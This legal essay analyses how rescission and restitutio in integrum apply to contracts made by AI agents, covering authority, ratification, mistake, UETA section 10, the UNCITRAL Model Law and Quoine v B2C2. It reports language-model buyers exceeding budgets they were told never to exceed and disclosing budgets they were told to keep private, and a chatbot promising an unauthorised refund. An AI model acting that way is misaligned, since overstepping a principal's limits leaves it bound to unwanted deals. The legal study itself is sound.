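# Restitutio in integrum and the reversal of AI agents' actions

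## What does it mean to undo a contract and restore both sides?

Restitutio in integrum is Latin for restoring something to its original, whole state. In English law and the legal systems descended from it, this is a condition for undoing a contract. A party who wants to set a contract aside because of a flaw in how it was made must be able to return both sides to the positions they held before it. Judges developed the rule mostly in the nineteenth century, in disputes over mines, shares and pianos. Companies now let software buy and sell for them, so courts may have to apply the rule to deals that no human read beforehand.

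Suppose a packaging company uses an AI agent to buy equipment. (An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as placing orders or editing records, for a person or company.) The agent asks about a sealing machine priced at £40,000, and the seller's AI agent replies that it is new. The company's agent orders the machine, the company pays, and the machine arrives. Three weeks later, a technician opens the casing and finds a worn motor and a four-year-old service sticker, so the company wants its money back.

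The parties to the sale are the principals, meaning the people or companies for whom the agents act. Here they are the packaging company and the seller, not their programs. We assume for now that the seller is responsible for what its agent wrote. The packaging company wants rescission, which sets a contract aside from the beginning because of a flaw in how the parties made it. The company would get its £40,000 back, and the seller would get the machine back.

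### Void, voidable and terminated contracts

A void contract never had any effect, while a voidable contract is valid unless and until the wronged party rescinds it. Tamblyn, in *Separating Rescission and Restitution*, explains that where a mistake makes a contract void, the seller still owns the goods. Misrepresentation only makes a contract voidable, so the packaging company owns the machine, and the seller owns the money, until the company rescinds. Only the company can make that choice, and it may keep the machine if it decides a used one will do.

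At common law, a party can rescind a contract without a court order. Frey (2026), in *Election Defined*, retells a foundational case from 1871. The London Pianoforte Company sold nine pianos to Adams for £205, took £68 in cash and gave him four months to pay the rest. It then discovered that he had no intention of paying. The company rescinded the sale by claiming the pianos back in its court pleadings on the ground of fraud, and ownership returned to it. A judge may still have to decide afterwards whether the party had the right to rescind. If it didn't, Davies and Hare warn in *Limits of rescission for misrepresentation*, the attempt might itself be a breach serious enough to let the other side end the contract.

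Ending a contract for breach differs from undoing it, although lawyers long used the word "rescind" for both. The House of Lords separated the two in 1979, in Lord Wilberforce's speech in *Johnson and another v Agnew*, reported in Estates Gazette. A buyer had agreed to pay £117,000 for a country property but never completed the purchase, and the sellers' lenders repossessed the land and sold it. Some earlier judges had refused contract damages to sellers in that position, partly because they thought that ending the contract cancelled it from the start. Lord Wilberforce rejected that reasoning and held that termination for breach releases both parties only from future duties. Rights they have already acquired survive, and the party in default owes damages. He relied on the Australian judge Owen Dixon, who had written in 1933 that when a contract is rescinded for fraud, by contrast, the parties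 are to be "restored, so far as may be, to the position they occupied before".

If the sealing machine had been new, as described, but had arrived disastrously late, the packaging company could have terminated the contract and claimed the money value of punctual delivery. Rescission would instead return the company to its position before the order, when it had £40,000 and no machine. Sometimes the same facts support both claims (for example, the word "new" may also be a promise in the contract), and the company then has to choose between them.

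### Grounds for rescission

The company's ground for undoing the contract is misrepresentation, a false statement of fact that helps to persuade the other party to contract. The statement can be an honest mistake. Duress is illegitimate pressure, such as a threat, that forces a party into the deal. Undue influence is the abuse of a position of trust or dominance over someone. Unconscionable conduct is closely related and means exploiting another person's serious weakness to get a bargain that no fair dealer would take.

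Mistake is an awkward fit among the grounds for rescission, because a sufficiently basic mistake makes a contract void, leaving nothing to rescind. Still, the leading treatise, whose contents are set out in Wildy's *The Law of Rescission* (2023), includes some mistakes among those grounds. It also has chapters on non-disclosure, which matters most in insurance, and on conflicts of interest, such as when a seller bribes the buyer's agent.

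### Why the wronged party must give something back

The packaging company has duties too, even though it did nothing wrong. If it could recover £40,000 and keep the machine, it would get the equipment for free. Smith, in *"Restitutio in Integrum" in Equitable Rescission*, quotes the classic statement from an English case of 1858 that a defrauded party who wants to rescind "must be in a state to rescind", meaning able to put the parties back where they were. An Ontario judge said more bluntly in 1881 that nobody can rescind for fraud, keep what he got under the contract and sue for what he gave. Lawyers call the victim's return of what it received counter-restitution.

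Rescission can require a party to return a large sum. Davies and Hare describe a 2016 appeal in which Deutsche Bank claimed about $177 million under a loan. The borrower answered that the bank had misrepresented LIBOR, the benchmark interest rate behind the loan, as genuine when banks were rigging it. Even if the borrower was right about everything, rescission would oblige it to return the outstanding principal of about $120 million, because it could not keep that money for nothing. The Court of Appeal therefore ordered it to pay that much before the trial.

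Tamblyn agrees that counter-restitution is needed to stop the rescinding party from profiting unjustly, but objects to making it a condition of rescission. His example is a half-performed contract that one party obtained by duress. If the victim has used up what it received and cannot return it, the usual rule leaves the victim bound to perform, and pay for, the other half. Tamblyn would let the victim cancel the contract first and settle what is owed in a separate claim. This is a good argument for a long supply contract, where most of the harm may still be to come. It matters much less for a one-off purchase like the sealing machine, and the received view in England still makes rescission conditional on counter-restitution.

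### The Roman remedy

The term restitutio in integrum comes from Roman law. The praetor, the magistrate in charge of civil justice, granted it to people whom the ordinary law would have held to a bad bargain. In Scott's (1932) translation, *The Digest or Pandects*, the opening passage on the subject in Justinian's Digest mentions victims of "intimidation, cunning, youth, or absence", and youth lasted until twenty-five. Du Plessis (1997), in *Compulsion in Roman Law*, describes the praetor as annulling the existing legal state in order to return to the former one. Both sides could be restored. When a young landowner had been cheated in a sale, the praetor ordered the buyer to hand back the land with its crops and take back the price. But if a young owner sold a slave and the buyer freed her, the seller got only a money claim. In Roman law, the phrase meant the relief itself, which a magistrate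 granted after examining the case, and which applied to inheritances and court judgments as well as contracts. In the common law, the relief is rescission, which a party can often carry out alone, and restitutio in integrum is a condition of it. Both senses appear in *The Western Bank of Scotland v Addie*, an 1867 appeal over a purchase of shares. Lord Cranworth used the phrase as the Scottish name for the relief, then inferred from the words themselves that a claimant must be able to restore the other side.

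### The four bars

A party with a good ground can still lose the right to rescind. Lawyers call the facts that end it bars to rescission:

- affirmation, where the wronged party chooses to keep the contract;
- delay, where it waits too long;
- impossibility of restoration, where the parties can no longer give back what they received, on either the strict or the more flexible standard that courts have applied;
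- third-party rights, where a good-faith purchaser has since paid for the asset without notice of the earlier owner's right to undo the sale.

Not everyone includes delay among the four bars to rescission. *Rescission of Contract*, an overview by the law firm Hall Ellis, leaves it out, and Tamblyn considers it redundant because other rules already serve the same purpose.

### Affirmation

The wronged party can affirm the contract by words or conduct, so long as it does so unequivocally. Hall Ellis gives the examples of continuing to use property supplied under the contract and insisting on payments due under it. The choice is final. Frey explains that the wronged party holds two powers, one to rescind and one to affirm, and that using either destroys the other. On the more usual account, it holds only the power to rescind, and "affirmation" is a label for various reasons why it can no longer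 use that power. If Frey is right, the seller of the sealing machine need not show that it relied on the buyer's decision to keep the machine.

A party cannot affirm in complete ignorance, but courts disagree about how much it has to know. The English rule dates from *Peyman v Lanjani*, decided in 1985: the party must know the facts and also know that they give it a legal right to get out. The Court of Appeal's *URE Energy Limited v Notting Hill Genesis* (2025) shows how far this goes. An electricity supplier had a contract that let it terminate if its customer merged with another body without prior approval. The customer merged in April 2018. The supplier's owner knew about the merger and carried on supplying and invoicing for seven months. He had only skim-read the contract, and he learned of the right from a solicitor in November, when relations had already collapsed. The supplier then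 terminated and claimed about £3.9 million. The court held that it had not affirmed, even though Lord Justice Males found the result "counter-intuitive". (The right here was an express right to terminate, but the court applied the same test of knowledge as for rescission.)

In Singapore the supplier would probably have lost. In *Strait Colonies Pte Ltd v SMRT Alpha Pte Ltd* (2018), a tenant took a lease in a shopping mall because the landlord had implied that it could run a bar and club with live entertainment there. The tenant knew by July 2014 that this was false, but still took possession in September, fitted out the premises, opened in November and paid rent. The trial judge thought knowing the facts was enough for affirmation, and found from WhatsApp messages that the tenant had also known of its right to rescind. The tenant lost its appeal and owed about S$2.7 million in rent and damages.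 According to Legal Wires, the Court of Appeal also settled that knowing the facts is enough under Singapore law.

The English rule protects people without lawyers better, but it also rewards a company for not reading its own contract. English courts limit the rule by presuming that a party with legal advisers knows its rights. The electricity supplier overcame that presumption only by giving up the confidentiality of its solicitors' advice and showing that nobody had told it of its rights.

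### When does a principal know what its agent knows?

A company knows things only through others, so a court has to decide whose knowledge counts as the company's. In the electricity case, it was the owner's. When a human agent is involved, the agent's knowledge can count too. According to an Estates Gazette report of a property case, the court treated a solicitor's knowledge as the client's because clients authorise their solicitors to receive information about the transaction for them.

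Suppose the seller's system sends over the sealing machine's service history four days after the sale. The purchasing agent files the document, which nobody at the company reads, and keeps ordering spare parts under the same contract. If a court treats the purchasing agent like the solicitor, the company has known the facts since day four, and in Singapore the spare-parts orders look like affirmation. In England the seller would also have to show that the company knew of its right to rescind, and the purchasing agent's files are unlikely to prove that. An unread file would not be "blind eye" knowledge either, which in the electricity case would have required a suspicion and a deliberate decision not to find out.

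The comparison with a solicitor is weak. A solicitor can see what a document means for the client and has a duty to pass it on, whereas a purchasing program may store a service history without comparing it with the sales description. The seller can argue that the company chose to receive its messages through the program. That argument seems strong if the seller sent a plain correction, but much weaker if the correct information was on page nine of an attachment.

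The seller may also have a defence in estoppel. The Court of Appeal explained that a party can lose a right if it unequivocally represents, by words or conduct, that it will not enforce that right, and the other side relies on this to its detriment. The party making the representation need not realise what it is doing. A seller that bought extra stock because the spare-parts orders kept coming could therefore try this argument without proving what anyone at the buyer's company knew.

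### Delay

Delay can count as affirmation, since long silence from a party that knows its position can amount to a choice to keep the contract. Otherwise, delay generally bars rescission only if it amounts to laches, meaning delay that would make it unfair to grant the remedy. Davies and Hare draw this from *Salt v Stratstone*, a 2015 Court of Appeal decision that doubted an older, harsher approach to lapse of time. According to Standing, of the law firm Gowling WLG, Salt bought a "brand new" sports car in 2007 that was in fact two years old and had been in a collision. He tried to reject it in 2008 after defects appeared, and he sued in 2009. Documents that emerged in the lawsuit then showed that the car had not been new, and he could still rescind despite the delay.

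Davies and Hare nevertheless insist that victims must choose promptly. They cite buyers of gold bullion who asked for rescission only as a fallback, when their main claim failed, and lost. Frey finds no general rule that a party must choose within a reasonable time, but says time matters when it makes the choice unequivocal. The two positions are closer than they sound, because delay does little harm while the victim is unaware of the flaw, and the main risk comes from knowing about it and waiting to see how the bargain turns out.

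For the packaging company, that danger starts when the technician reports the worn motor. Hall Ellis notes that a party has a relatively short period to make enquiries and decide. If the purchasing agent keeps ordering parts on schedule during that period, the company has the knowledge and its own software's orders are the conduct. Someone has to stop those orders while the company decides.

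## When does an AI agent's mistake give a right to undo the deal?

In the sealing-machine sale, the seller's agent made the false statement. Suppose instead that the seller describes its machine accurately and the buyer's own agent makes the mistake. The packaging company told its agent to buy one machine for no more than £45,000, but the agent orders one for £58,000. The company wants to undo the deal.

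An agent's error is not in itself a ground for rescission. The grounds mostly concern what happened between the two principals, such as a false statement or a threat, whereas an agent that ignores its budget has failed only its own principal. The company is therefore bound by its purchase of the £58,000 machine unless it can show that the agent had no authority to make the contract, that the seller misrepresented something, or that the deal rested on a mistake of a kind the law recognises.

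If the company succeeds, it and the seller go back to their earlier positions. Resetting the agent's software would not return the machine or the money.

James Toomey, who teaches contract law at the University of Iowa, argues that two language models cannot make a contract by exchanging messages, because neither is trying to communicate anything and the usual reasons for enforcing promises all refer to what people think and want. On that view, a deal that rested only on such an exchange would be void, so there would be no contract to undo. Hoffman replies in *Agentic...Zombies?* that agents in practice work for companies, and that a supplier who has shipped the goods has relied on the deal. He also worries that "my agent did it, not me" would become a perfect excuse. In the United States, legislation largely settles the point. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model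 statute that 49 states have adopted, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract even if no individual reviewed what they did. Toomey also accepts that people can agree in advance to be bound by a program's output, so his objection would probably invalidate few commercial deals.

### How often do agents overspend?

Companies already delegate bargaining to software. According to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), Walmart uses agents from a company called Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers.

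The best-documented test of overspending comes from *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), in which language models bargained with each other over real cars, electronic devices and properties. Each of the nine models played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. For each of 50 products, they ran five negotiations with different budgets, from 20% above the retail price down to 20% below the seller's wholesale cost. The buyer's instructions were to get the lowest price and not to exceed the budget "under any circumstances". A negotiation ended when the buyer accepted or walked away, or after 30 rounds.

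Every model sometimes exceeded its budget. GPT-4o-mini bought over budget in 0.36% of all negotiations, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini in between 2% and 3%, and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in 11.76%. (The researchers write that GPT-3.5 also exceeded 10%, but their table gives 6.25%.) No model overspent when its budget was at or above the retail price, so all the breaches came from the three lower budgets, where Qwen2.5-7B must have overspent in about one negotiation in five. Sellers' agents also erred, selling below wholesale cost in 0.31% to 7.91% of negotiations.

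These rates are a poor guide to the agents that companies use now. All nine models date from mid-2025 or earlier, the better negotiators tended to make fewer errors, and some of the budgets were too low for any sensible deal. But a buyer that makes thousands of purchases will notice even a 1% error rate.

The buyers' agents in the experiment had instructions not to reveal their budgets unless necessary, so a seller often could not tell that an agent had overspent. Some agents revealed their budgets anyway. Sellers' agents then set their prices at the budget figure, even when it was above the list price, and the buyers' agents accepted. Those buyers overpaid but could not complain that their agents had exceeded their limits, because the prices were within budget.

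### The agent had no authority

Authority is the power a principal gives an agent to make contracts on its behalf. It can be express, as in a written instruction to buy one machine for up to £45,000, or implied, covering whatever reasonably goes with the task. If a human employee with that instruction agrees to pay £58,000, then by default the contract does not bind the employer.

The employer then has nothing to rescind. If money or goods have already changed hands, each side can usually claim back what it handed over through the law of unjust enrichment, which requires people to return gains they have no right to keep. Restitutio in integrum does not apply as such, although the result may look much the same.

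The law of apparent authority protects sellers from having contracts defeated by a buyer's private instructions to its agent. A principal cannot deny an agent's authority if its own words or conduct made the agent appear to have it, and the seller relied on that appearance. The agent's own assurances are not enough. Suppose the packaging company connected its purchasing agent to the seller's ordering system, gave it payment details and paid for its orders without complaint for six months. The seller has good reason to think the agent is authorised to buy machines and does not know about the £45,000 limit. If apparent authority applies to software as it does to an employee, the contract binds the company.

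The answer changes if the purchasing agent revealed its limit during the bargaining and then agreed to a price above it. The seller could hardly claim that the agent appeared to have authority to spend £58,000. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* describes protocols for disclosing the limits of an agent's authority to merchants before it buys. A buyer that wants to rely on its spending limit against sellers has a strong reason to use such a protocol.

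### Ratification

A principal can also approve an unauthorised contract afterwards. This is called ratification, and it makes the contract binding as if the agent had been authorised from the start. A principal can ratify through conduct, such as keeping the goods and paying the invoice.

Hoffman gives an example from a paper he wrote with Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan who now runs the American Arbitration Association. A company's purchasing agent completes 12,000 transactions with hundreds of suppliers over a weekend. Because of a configuration error, it accepts a clause that makes the company cover certain supplier losses. On Monday the staff take in the goods and pay the invoices as usual. Under US law, as Hoffman describes it, a principal who knowingly accepts the benefit of an unauthorised act ratifies the whole act, including terms it never saw. If the company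 pleads ignorance, he expects the answer to be that it was wilfully blind.

That answer seems too quick, at least in England, where ratification generally requires the principal to know the material facts or to have accepted the risk of whatever they might be. A company that takes in goods on Monday morning knows it has bought something but may not know about the clause, and not reading the clause is no more wilful blindness than not reading the service history was. The suppliers' case is much stronger against a company that never looks at any of its agent's contracts, which has arguably accepted the risk. It becomes stronger still if an employee finds the clause and deliveries continue.

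Ratification cures only the lack of authority. If one of the suppliers lied about its goods, the company can still rescind that contract for misrepresentation, unless it also affirmed the contract by accepting the goods.

### Does agency law fit software?

All of this relies on rules that courts made for human agents. *The Next AI Frontier* (Davis Wright Tremaine, October 2025) noted that courts had yet to apply those rules to autonomous AI systems. The rules fit such systems imperfectly because legal agency is a relationship between two persons who both consent to it, and software cannot consent.

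It is also unclear whose agent the software is. *AI Agents are not ready* points out that an AI agent's trainer, host, application developer and user all shape its behaviour, whereas agency law assumes one principal and one agent. It adds that AI agents cannot fulfil a human agent's duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, agrees that agency law lacks adequate tools for the problem, but would adapt it rather than abandon it.

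The most practical difference is that a human agent who wrongly claims to have authority may have to compensate the seller, while an AI tool cannot be liable in this way, as Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* observes. If the packaging company escapes the contract because its software lacked authority, the seller may have to bear the loss alone. A court that notices this will probably be more willing to find that the software had apparent authority.

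The alternative is to treat the software as a tool. The order is then the company's own act, as if an employee had sent it by fax, and the spending limit is a setting that failed. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law takes this approach in its guide to a model law on automated contracts, which describes automated systems as tools with no independent will or legal personality (UNCITRAL, 2025). On this analysis, the agent's authority is not an issue, and a company that wants to escape the contract must usually rely on mistake.

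Not everyone thinks the tool analysis extends that far. Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce* quotes the legal scholar LH Scholz, who argues that vague instructions to an algorithm do not show enough intention to support a contractual promise. That is a fair objection for an instruction like "get us whatever the factory needs", but a weak one when the company named the machine and the price.

If the seller could not see a limit on the agent, the contract binds the company under both approaches, through apparent authority in agency law or because the order was the company's own act if the software is a tool. The choice matters when the seller knew that something was wrong. Under agency law, the company can then argue that its agent had no authority, while under the tool analysis it has to prove a mistake. The tool analysis seems the safer prediction for now, because it doesn't require a court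 to find that a program can consent. FBT Gibbons' *Contracting by Agent* makes the related point that a court can decide whether a deal binds a human principal without deciding whether the machine is a person.

### The other side misrepresented something

The contract is voidable in the original example, where the seller's agent called a used machine new. The seller may object that its software made the statement.

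Air Canada's customer-service chatbot promised a passenger a refund that contradicted the airline's published policy. Hoffman recounts that the airline, in its defence, called the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A Canadian tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and the airline was responsible for what appeared there. The dispute was about money rather than rescission, but it would be odd to hold a company responsible for its chatbot's statements in the first case and not the second.

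Even an honest misstatement is enough to give the buyer a right to undo the deal, so nobody has to ask whether the seller's program "believed" that the machine was new. The question would matter if the buyer wanted damages for fraud.

The buyer still has to show that the statement helped to persuade it, which is harder when only its software read the message. With a human purchasing officer, a court would ask what the officer relied on. With an AI agent, the best evidence may be the agent's instructions. If the buyer told the agent to buy only new machines, the word "new" clearly mattered. If the instructions didn't cover this, the buyer could change "new" to "used" in the seller's message, run the agent again and see whether it still places the order. But an agent built on a language model can respond differently to the same message, so a single run would prove little.

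### One side was mistaken

English law rarely releases a party from a contract simply because they were wrong. The contract is void if both sides share a mistake so basic that performance would be essentially different from what they agreed. It is also void if one side is mistaken about the terms and the other knows it. In a 1939 case, a seller quoted a price for hare skins by the pound when the parties had been negotiating by the piece. The buyer must have realised this was a mistake, and so could not enforce the contract. A contract normally remains binding if the other side neither knew of the mistake nor had reason to suspect it, or if the mistake was only about whether the deal was a good one.

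The company could not undo the £58,000 order under these rules. The order stated the price correctly, and the seller meant to accept it. The company's only mistake was thinking its agent would obey the limit. The company would have a better case if the agent had ordered 100 sealing machines for a factory with one packing line, at least if the seller knew about the factory.

US law is somewhat more generous, and makes the contract voidable instead of void. Stern and Greenwood's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* sets out the test from the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American law. The mistake must concern a basic assumption behind the contract and have a material effect that hurts the mistaken party, who must not bear the risk of the mistake. Either the other side must also have known or had reason to know of the mistake, or enforcing the contract must be unconscionable.

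In their example, a customer needs to attend a conference in Paris, Texas, and the agent books a trip to Paris, France. The customer assumed that the agent would get the city right, and the error does real harm. A French hotel would normally have no reason to suspect a mistake. They ask whether it would make a difference if the agent had left the hotel a note saying that the guest was attending a conference in Paris, Texas. It surely should, although the note would first have to reach a person or system able to act on it.

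Risk is the harder part of the test. Stern and Greenwood ask whether agents' failures are so well known that customers accept the risk simply by using them. Published error rates make it easier every year for sellers to argue that they do. But a customer who has set a clear limit has done more to avoid the mistake than many people who deal through human assistants.

When programs act on both sides, someone also has to decide whose knowledge counts, which Singapore's Court of Appeal did in *Quoine v B2C2*.

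### Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act has its own rule for one kind of mistake. Suppose a man orders mugs from a shop's automated sales system. He types 100 instead of 10, and the system accepts the order at once without a confirmation page. Section 10(2) lets him avoid the transaction if he meets five conditions. The first two appear in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Change or error during transmission of electronic record*, and the others in the version from the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes:

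1. He must be an individual who made an error "in dealing with the electronic agent of another person". The shop's sales system is that electronic agent.
2. The system must have given him no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. A page asking him to confirm 100 mugs would normally defeat his claim.
3. When he learns of the error, he must promptly tell the shop about it and say that he did not intend to be bound by the order.
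4. He must take reasonable steps to return the mugs, or to destroy them if the shop tells him to.
5. He must not have used the mugs or received any benefit or value from them.

These conditions amount to a statutory form of restitutio in integrum. The Act's official comment justifies them on the familiar ground that undoing a mistaken transaction normally requires restitution. The requirement of prompt notice serves the same purpose as the bar for delay. The rule that the buyer must not have used the mugs partly serves the purpose of the bar for affirmation, and also ensures that the shop gets back what it sent.

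The Act is much stricter than rescission about benefits that the buyer cannot return. A buyer who drinks from one of the mugs loses the right to undo the deal, whereas a court ordering rescission can sometimes accept money instead. According to the official comment, someone who buys information benefits by gaining access to it, so sending it back is not enough. Under the comment, a buyer also cannot make adequate restitution, and must keep the thing bought, if its value changes between its arrival and the first chance to return it. Section 10(2) is therefore of little use to anyone who buys shares or cryptocurrency by mistake.

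The shop cannot use its terms and conditions to remove the right, but it can easily prevent the problem by adding a confirmation page, which the drafters wanted to encourage.

### Does section 10 help someone whose own agent made the error?

Several commentators read section 10(2) as a right to reverse an AI agent's mistakes. Stern and Greenwood write that it lets users reverse transactions if their agent gave them no way to prevent or correct the error. They advise suppliers of shopping agents to build in a review step, partly because a customer who sees the order and doesn't change it has arguably ratified it. The Future of Privacy Forum reads the section similarly. Proskauer is more cautious, saying that section 10 "may be relevant" when an agent misunderstands a prompt or invents something, and that the contract and the general law of mistake cover the rest.

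The individual must have made the error, and the electronic agent must be another person's, so the text does not support the broad reading. The official comment explicitly limits the rule to errors by individuals. It classifies an error by an electronic agent as a "system error", which falls under the other parts of section 10 or the general law of mistake.

In Proskauer's example, a user asks for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians" dog food, and the agent orders 101 two-packs of food for Dalmatians. Any human reader would have understood the request. The user's own software made the error, so section 10(2) gives the user no right to return the dog food.

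The section may still help in a narrower case, where the user types the wrong quantity into the shop's own chatbot. The error is then human, and the chatbot is another person's electronic agent. An independent company's shopping assistant is harder to classify, because the company supplies it but the customer uses it to buy. The broad reading would be more plausible if the assistant were acting for the shop.

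Section 10(1) can cover errors by machines, but only if the parties have agreed on a security procedure to detect errors in the messages between them. If one side follows the procedure, the other does not, and the procedure would have revealed the error, the side that followed it may avoid the effect of the faulty message. Suppose two companies agree that their systems will check every order over 50 units with a matching code. The buyer's system sends the code for 100 units, but a fault changes the order to 1,000, and the seller's system never runs the check. The buyer can avoid the effect of the larger order, whether the fault was human or mechanical.

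### The UNCITRAL Model Law

The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted on 11 July 2024, deals with the errors that section 10(2) leaves out. That December, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution without a vote recommending that all states consider it (UN General Assembly, *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, 2024). A model law has no force in a country until its legislature enacts it. The UN Information Service (2024) reported that UNCITRAL's earlier texts on electronic commerce had become law in over a hundred jurisdictions, but the first of those texts dates from 1996.

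Article 7 determines who an automated order is attributed to. Any attribution procedure the parties have agreed on applies. Otherwise, the order is attributed to the person who uses the system to place orders. UNCITRAL lists factors that may identify this person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. For the sealing machine order, these factors point to the packaging company, not the firm that built its purchasing agent. The order is still attributed to the company if it was unexpected. Article 7 does not determine whether the contract stands, and it does not change the law of agency.

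Article 8 comes closest to a special remedy for an agent's mistake. It is optional because some drafters thought existing law was enough and feared that a new rule would interfere with it. Where a country adopts it and the parties have not agreed otherwise, the other side may not rely on an automated action if the party using the system could not reasonably have expected the action, and the other side knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the party did not expect it.

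The £58,000 order would probably fail this test, since the seller knew nothing about the limit. The order for 100 machines is more likely to pass, though the seller could still argue that the company should have expected trouble. UNCITRAL notes that information about how a system works may be relevant to what its user could reasonably expect, and a company that has read Zhu and colleagues' results will struggle to argue that overspending was unforeseeable. But most users would be astonished by a hundredfold error in quantity.

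It is hard to decide whether the other side ought to have known of the mistake when its own agent handled the whole exchange. The drafters considered a general rule about state of mind, under which a court might look at how a party designed its system and the circumstances in which it deployed it. They left the rule out, so judges will have to decide.

Article 8 also leaves open what happens after performance. It stops the seller from relying on the order but does not expressly make the contract void or voidable, and it has no equivalent of the duty in section 10(2) to return what one received. If the company has run one of the 100 machines for a month, national law determines what the company owes.

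UNCITRAL encourages parties to settle such questions in their contracts. A trading platform, for example, can have rules for reversing erroneous trades. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard terms for this purpose at the European Law Institute. The May 2026 version of their *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* was still a working draft that the institute had not adopted.

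### Can existing contract law cope?

The American Arbitration Association's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?* (April 2026) summarises McCormack and Hoffman's argument that courts and regulators will decide disputes with doctrines that nobody designed for autonomous agents, and that the results are likely to be costly, fragmented and unpredictable. They want the companies building the market for AI agent transactions to design the legal arrangements and supporting institutions in advance. The association sells dispute resolution and would be one of those institutions, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

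Some of their concerns are more about evidence and the number of parties or transactions than about doctrine. Two agents may negotiate changes to published terms and leave separate logs, so that a court has to decide which record is the contract. A single failed purchase can involve the buyer, the supplier, the platform, the model's developer and the payment processor, each with a reason to blame the others. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026), which introduces an interview with the two authors, adds the prospect of class actions over one error repeated in thousands or even millions of transactions.

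Zhai (2026) argues the opposite in *Autonomous systems*, concluding that existing contract law is flexible enough to deal with the legal status of autonomous systems, the validity of the contracts they form and the treatment of unexpected outputs, without a special regime for any of them. UNCITRAL started from a similar assumption, which is why Article 8 is optional.

Zhai seems right about the single dispute. A judge can apply the existing rules on authority, misrepresentation and mistake to the sealing machine, even if the result is hard to predict. But the answers differ from place to place. If an agent orders 100 machines instead of one and the seller realises the mistake, the contract is void in England and voidable under the American Restatement. Under Article 8, the seller may not rely on the order.

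These differences are manageable for one contract but much less so for Hoffman's 12,000. Some suppliers may have noticed the strange clause while others did not. Some will have been paid, and some of the goods will already be in use. A court might have to decide supplier by supplier whether there was a contract and what each side must give back, even though the company made only one configuration error.

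## What did the court decide when trading programs dealt at 250 times the market price?

*Quoine v B2C2* is the leading common-law case on mistake in contracts that programs made without human supervision. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, and B2C2, an English company, used its own software to trade on it. On 19 April 2017, that software sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

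B2C2 won at trial in 2019, and four of the five appeal judges upheld its claim for breach of contract. Singapore's chief justice, Menon (2020), gave the majority's reasons in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd*. Lord Mance, a retired judge of the UK Supreme Court, dissented.

### The failed price feed and the fallback price

Quoine also traded on its own exchange as a market maker, a trader that constantly offers to buy and to sell and earns the difference between the two prices. By its own estimate, it made about 98% of the market-making trades there. A program collected prices from other exchanges and used them to set Quoine's offers. On 13 April, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update this program, which lost access to outside prices and stopped making offers. Nobody noticed, because the warning for this kind of failure was switched off. Over the next six days, trading used up the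 remaining offers.

Two customers, a firm called Pulsar and a Mr Tomita, were trading with ether borrowed from Quoine. The exchange's software continually calculated what it would cost to buy the ether back at the prices on offer, to check whether they could repay. With so few offers left, it calculated that neither could safely cover the loan. Late on 19 April, it began automatically buying ether for them at the best price available.

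According to the trial judge in *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (Thorley, 2019), Pulsar's first purchases cost about 0.04 bitcoin per ether, the normal rate. Quoine's old offers then ran out, and the price rose to as much as 1 bitcoin. At 11.52 pm, B2C2's software offered ether at about 10 bitcoin. There was no cheaper offer, so the exchange's software bought it.

B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had chosen that price. His software normally based its prices on the 20 best offers on the exchange and would have stopped if it found too few, so he gave it a fallback price to keep it running day and night without supervision. He started with an extremely high number, later used about 50 bitcoin per ether, and settled on 10 in June 2016, partly so that the exchange would not reject the order. He wanted a price that B2C2 "would not regret" if somebody accepted it.

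B2C2 sold 309.2518 ether in 13 trades (Thorley counted seven) and received 3,092.517116 bitcoin. At the market rate of 0.04 bitcoin per ether, it would have received about 12.4, so the breakdown brought it about 3,080 extra. By the dollar values in B2C2's own software, it had sold about $15,000 of ether for $3.7 million of bitcoin. Pulsar had only 13.5 bitcoin in its account, but the exchange's software did not check this and debited more than 3,000.

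Boonen saw the trades the next morning and at 6.15 sent Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Quoine cancelled the trades that day and reversed the account entries, which put both sides back where they had started in its own records. The courts had to decide whether Quoine had been entitled to do this.

### Could the exchange cancel under its own terms?

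Quoine's terms of use said that filling an order was "irreversible". Quoine asked the court to imply a further term allowing it to reverse trades that a technical fault had caused at abnormal prices. Menon refused because courts imply terms only to fill gaps, and there was no gap here. Quoine also argued that the irreversibility term bound only its customers, but nothing in the wording exempted Quoine.

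Quoine then relied on a risk statement it had posted on its website in March 2017, under which it "may cancel" a transaction that took effect at "an aberrant value". The court held that this statement had never become part of the contract. Quoine had reserved the right to change its terms without notice, but Menon held that customers still needed a reasonable way to discover a change, and Quoine had merely uploaded a document that looked like a summary of risks.

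He also thought the clause would not have covered these trades. It applied to prices that the exchange's system had miscalculated and the customer had never intended, whereas B2C2's software had quoted the price Boonen gave it. Quoine's reading would have let the exchange cancel any bargain it found unreasonable.

A properly drafted clause would probably have avoided the dispute. Other cryptocurrency exchanges already had one, and stock exchanges have similar rules for cancelling erroneous trades. Quoine adopted such a clause in September 2017. Thorley listed six other failures, including the lack of any mechanism to stop trading when the exchange ran out of offers.

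### Whose knowledge counts when a program makes the contract?

Quoine had no right to cancel the trades, so it had to show that the trades themselves were flawed. It argued that Pulsar and Tomita had bought the ether by mistake. Neither was a party to the lawsuit, but the majority assumed without deciding that Quoine could rely on their mistake.

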